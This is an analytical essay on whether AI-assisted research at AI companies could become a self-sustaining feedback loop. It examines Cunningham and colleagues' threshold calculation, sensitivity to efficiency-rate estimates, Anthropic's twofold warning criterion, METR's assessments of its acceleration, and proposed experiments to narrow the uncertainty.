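With AI's help, progress is faster than on the same path without it by a factor of 1/(1 − r × s). If s is 0.25, the factor is 1.14 when r is 0.5, 1.33 when r is 1, and 2 when r is 2. Acceleration is therefore evidence about r × s, but not about r alone. Progress could have doubled in speed because r is 2 and s is 0.25, or because r is 0.75 and s is 2/3, in which case progress would still slow down after full automation.

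### From staff surveys to a threshold

The test that Cunningham and colleagues base on the Epoch Capabilities Index breaks r × s into parts that researchers could measure. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration amounts to

(g_A / g_I) × (rise in research input per index point) × (index points per log unit of efficiency) > 1

The first factor, r, is one because they set both growth rates at ln 3. The third factor, 6.5, is their estimate of the slope of models' index scores against the logarithm of training compute. They assume that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score as much as doubling compute does, which at this slope is about 4.5 points.

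Research input must rise by more than 1/6.5 for each index point, which gives their threshold of 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research as a whole 15 per cent more productive.

No study has measured the middle factor, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed about a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spreading that gain over the 16 points gives (ln 4)/16, or about 9 per cent per point. Multiplying the three factors then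 gives 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

Even this is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies to people's own work, which is only part of research input. With a labour share of a third, four times as much labour raises research input by a factor of 1.6. This lowers the gain to 3 per cent per point and the product to 0.19.

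An average over 16 points also hides any change within that range. If the effect was close to zero in early 2025, the most recent points must have added more than the average. Anthropic has reported that the amount of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When it compared research decisions made by Claude and by its staff, Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. These figures suggest that the loop is getting stronger, but neither can be converted into a percentage per index point. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

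### Whether the result depends on the efficiency rate

The efficiency rate appears in the first factor, so a higher rate lowers the threshold. The table keeps everything else at the values Cunningham and colleagues use.

| Efficiency gain per year | r | Rise in research input needed per index point | Product of the factors at the observed 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3x | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
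| 6x | 1.63 | 9.4% | 0.92 |
| 7x | 1.77 | 8.7% | 1.00 |
| 10x | 2.10 | 7.3% | 1.18 |

The conclusion changes at about 7x a year, which is well within the range of published estimates. But the table overstates how much the choice of estimate matters, because it varies the efficiency rate while holding the 6.5 fixed. Estimates based on a capability index divide the yearly gain from better software by the gain from one log unit of compute. The third factor in the condition is that same gain from compute, so it cancels when the factors are multiplied. This leaves the number of index points that better software adds each year, about 7 on Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

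The Rosetta Stone paper gives two estimates of the efficiency rate: 2.7x a year from comparing all models, and 6x from comparing models within the LLaMA families, where compute explained less of the gain in capability. A forecaster who prefers 6x should also lower the slope in the third factor from 6.5 to about 3.6 if it is biased in the same way, which would raise the threshold from 9 to 17 per cent. A faster efficiency rate strengthens the loop only if it means that software contributed more index points and compute fewer. The check therefore depends on the disputed rate, but less than the simple division does.

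### How much stronger the loop would have to be

In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That would imply an r × s between 0.1 and 0.2, well below the 0.56 from the staff survey but in line with the estimate of 0.19 that allows for the labour share.

Another method described by Cunningham and colleagues can give the same range. It treats a better model as worth a certain number of extra copies of a worse one, and older estimates imply that one index point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If companies divide their budgets well, each point raises research input by this figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Nobody outside the companies knows that share. If it were a tenth, each point would add 1.5 to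 3 per cent, and the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to reach the 15 per cent threshold. The share would have to be at least half for each point to add 15 per cent.

Naam also relies on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86 per cent of the time. They reached 80 per cent reliability on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's results were no better than the average for the year so far. On METR's coding benchmark, Mythos Preview reached 80 per cent reliability on tasks of about three hours. This gap is a good reason not to treat benchmark scores as measures of research ability. However, OpenAI's figures measure what AI can do alone, and a model that needs frequent correction can still save a researcher a lot of time.

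The loop could also strengthen for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1 per cent of speed-up cost about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, where a second robot adds little if the first can reach only the low branches.

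AI may also improve some parts of a system and not others. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the compute that process uses, overall efficiency would only double.

### Anthropic's twofold criterion

Anthropic's warning sign for automated research is a simpler test of whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that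 the company's July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November after about 11 weeks of access to company data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9x, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's latest published figure, in the Haiku 5.5 system card, was 1.7x. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models.

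These figures cover acceleration from every cause. In a passage quoted in Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI's effect was about 1.8x, slightly below the criterion. Applying the same share to METR's range gives 1.2x to 2.6x. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", but Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),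 he promised the company's own analysis in the following weeks.

METR published these results after Naam wrote, and they weaken his argument that progress showed no sign of accelerating, but they don't show that the loop can sustain itself. Suppose software had supplied half of earlier progress and compute kept growing at its old rate. An overall speed-up of 1.8x would then mean software was improving 2.6 times as fast as before. On the steady path described earlier, this corresponds to an r × s of about 0.6, close to the 0.56 from the staff survey. The match isn't independent evidence that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because the steady-path formula gives a value below one for any finite speed-up.

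A single jump in research input could also explain the acceleration, whatever the value of r. If AI's help suddenly made software progress 2.6 times as fast and then stopped improving, the Jones law implies that the speed-up would fade to about 1.2x after a year, assuming that λ is one and other research input grows at 1.15. With a λ of 0.4, the speed-up would still be 1.6x. Its duration is therefore more informative than its initial size, but METR's data cover only about a year since it began.

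### Why the check is weak

Progress has accelerated before without much help from AI. The growth rate on Epoch AI's capability scale almost doubled after April 2024, ten months before Claude Code came out. AI research labour can hardly explain such an early acceleration, and the cause is still unclear. Taking it as proof of a feedback loop would have been a mistake.

Several possible causes have changed together since that break. Companies taught models to reason at length, kept increasing training compute and gave their researchers AI agents. Reasoning methods work particularly well on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and the capability index mostly measures such tasks. METR acknowledges that this could make the improvement look larger than it is, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A few models can also dominate the trend. Todd warned in *Are the last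 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show one jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying pace, so the case for a continuing acceleration depends on unreleased models.

A speed-up that comes entirely from AI labour doesn't have to come from the feedback loop. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the typical researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. Some of this increase probably reflects better models, which made agents worth using. The rest is the company buying more AI labour, much as it might hire more people. If its stock of chips were fixed, it would have to take that computing power from other work. METR's 80 per cent includes both the gains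 from better models and the gains from buying more AI labour.

Outsiders also have to trust the companies. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A high estimate would make Anthropic's models look impressive shortly before its planned stock-market listing, while a low one would keep the company below its own warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

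The staff surveys are weaker evidence still. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. If self-reports were reliable and people's work were the only research input, a doubling over fewer than 4.5 index points would exceed the 15 per cent threshold. METR gave the polls very little weight because people answered with little thought and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

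### Experiments that would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of existing data will add little and propose three kinds of experiment. One would isolate the contribution of training data. Researchers could train old and new model designs on both old and new data, and compare how much compute each combination needs to reach the same performance. The comparison would reduce the error in g_A that comes from crediting research staff with gains that a company bought from outside suppliers. Researchers would need a separate test to learn whether AI could produce equally good data itself.

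Another experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much they improve the software. It would reduce the error in the labour share, which moved the fixed-compute break-even rate from 15x to 116x a year. It could also test whether labour can replace compute, which existing data don't settle. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising the amount of labour too, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost.

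A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Suppose they answered 20, 40 and 68 per cent. These answers fit the Cobb-Douglas formula exactly, because 1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68, and they imply a λ of 0.75 and a labour share of 0.35. If doubling both inputs sped up progress by more than 68 per cent, labour and compute would be complements, and fixed compute would eventually limit the pace of research.

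Ho and Whitfill also want to know whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If researchers could reliably predict this, experiment compute would be less of a bottleneck. Testing it would also show how much of the measured g_A depends on growing training runs, and so how far to reduce g_A when compute stops growing. But a test at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, and only a few companies can afford that.

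None of these experiments would measure how much a better model raises research input, which Cunningham and colleagues had to take from a staff survey. They propose a randomised trial to measure it. A company could give some research teams a new model, leave others with the previous one, and compare how much the two groups improve the software. Dividing the difference by the gap between the models' index scores would give a figure to compare with the 15 per cent threshold.
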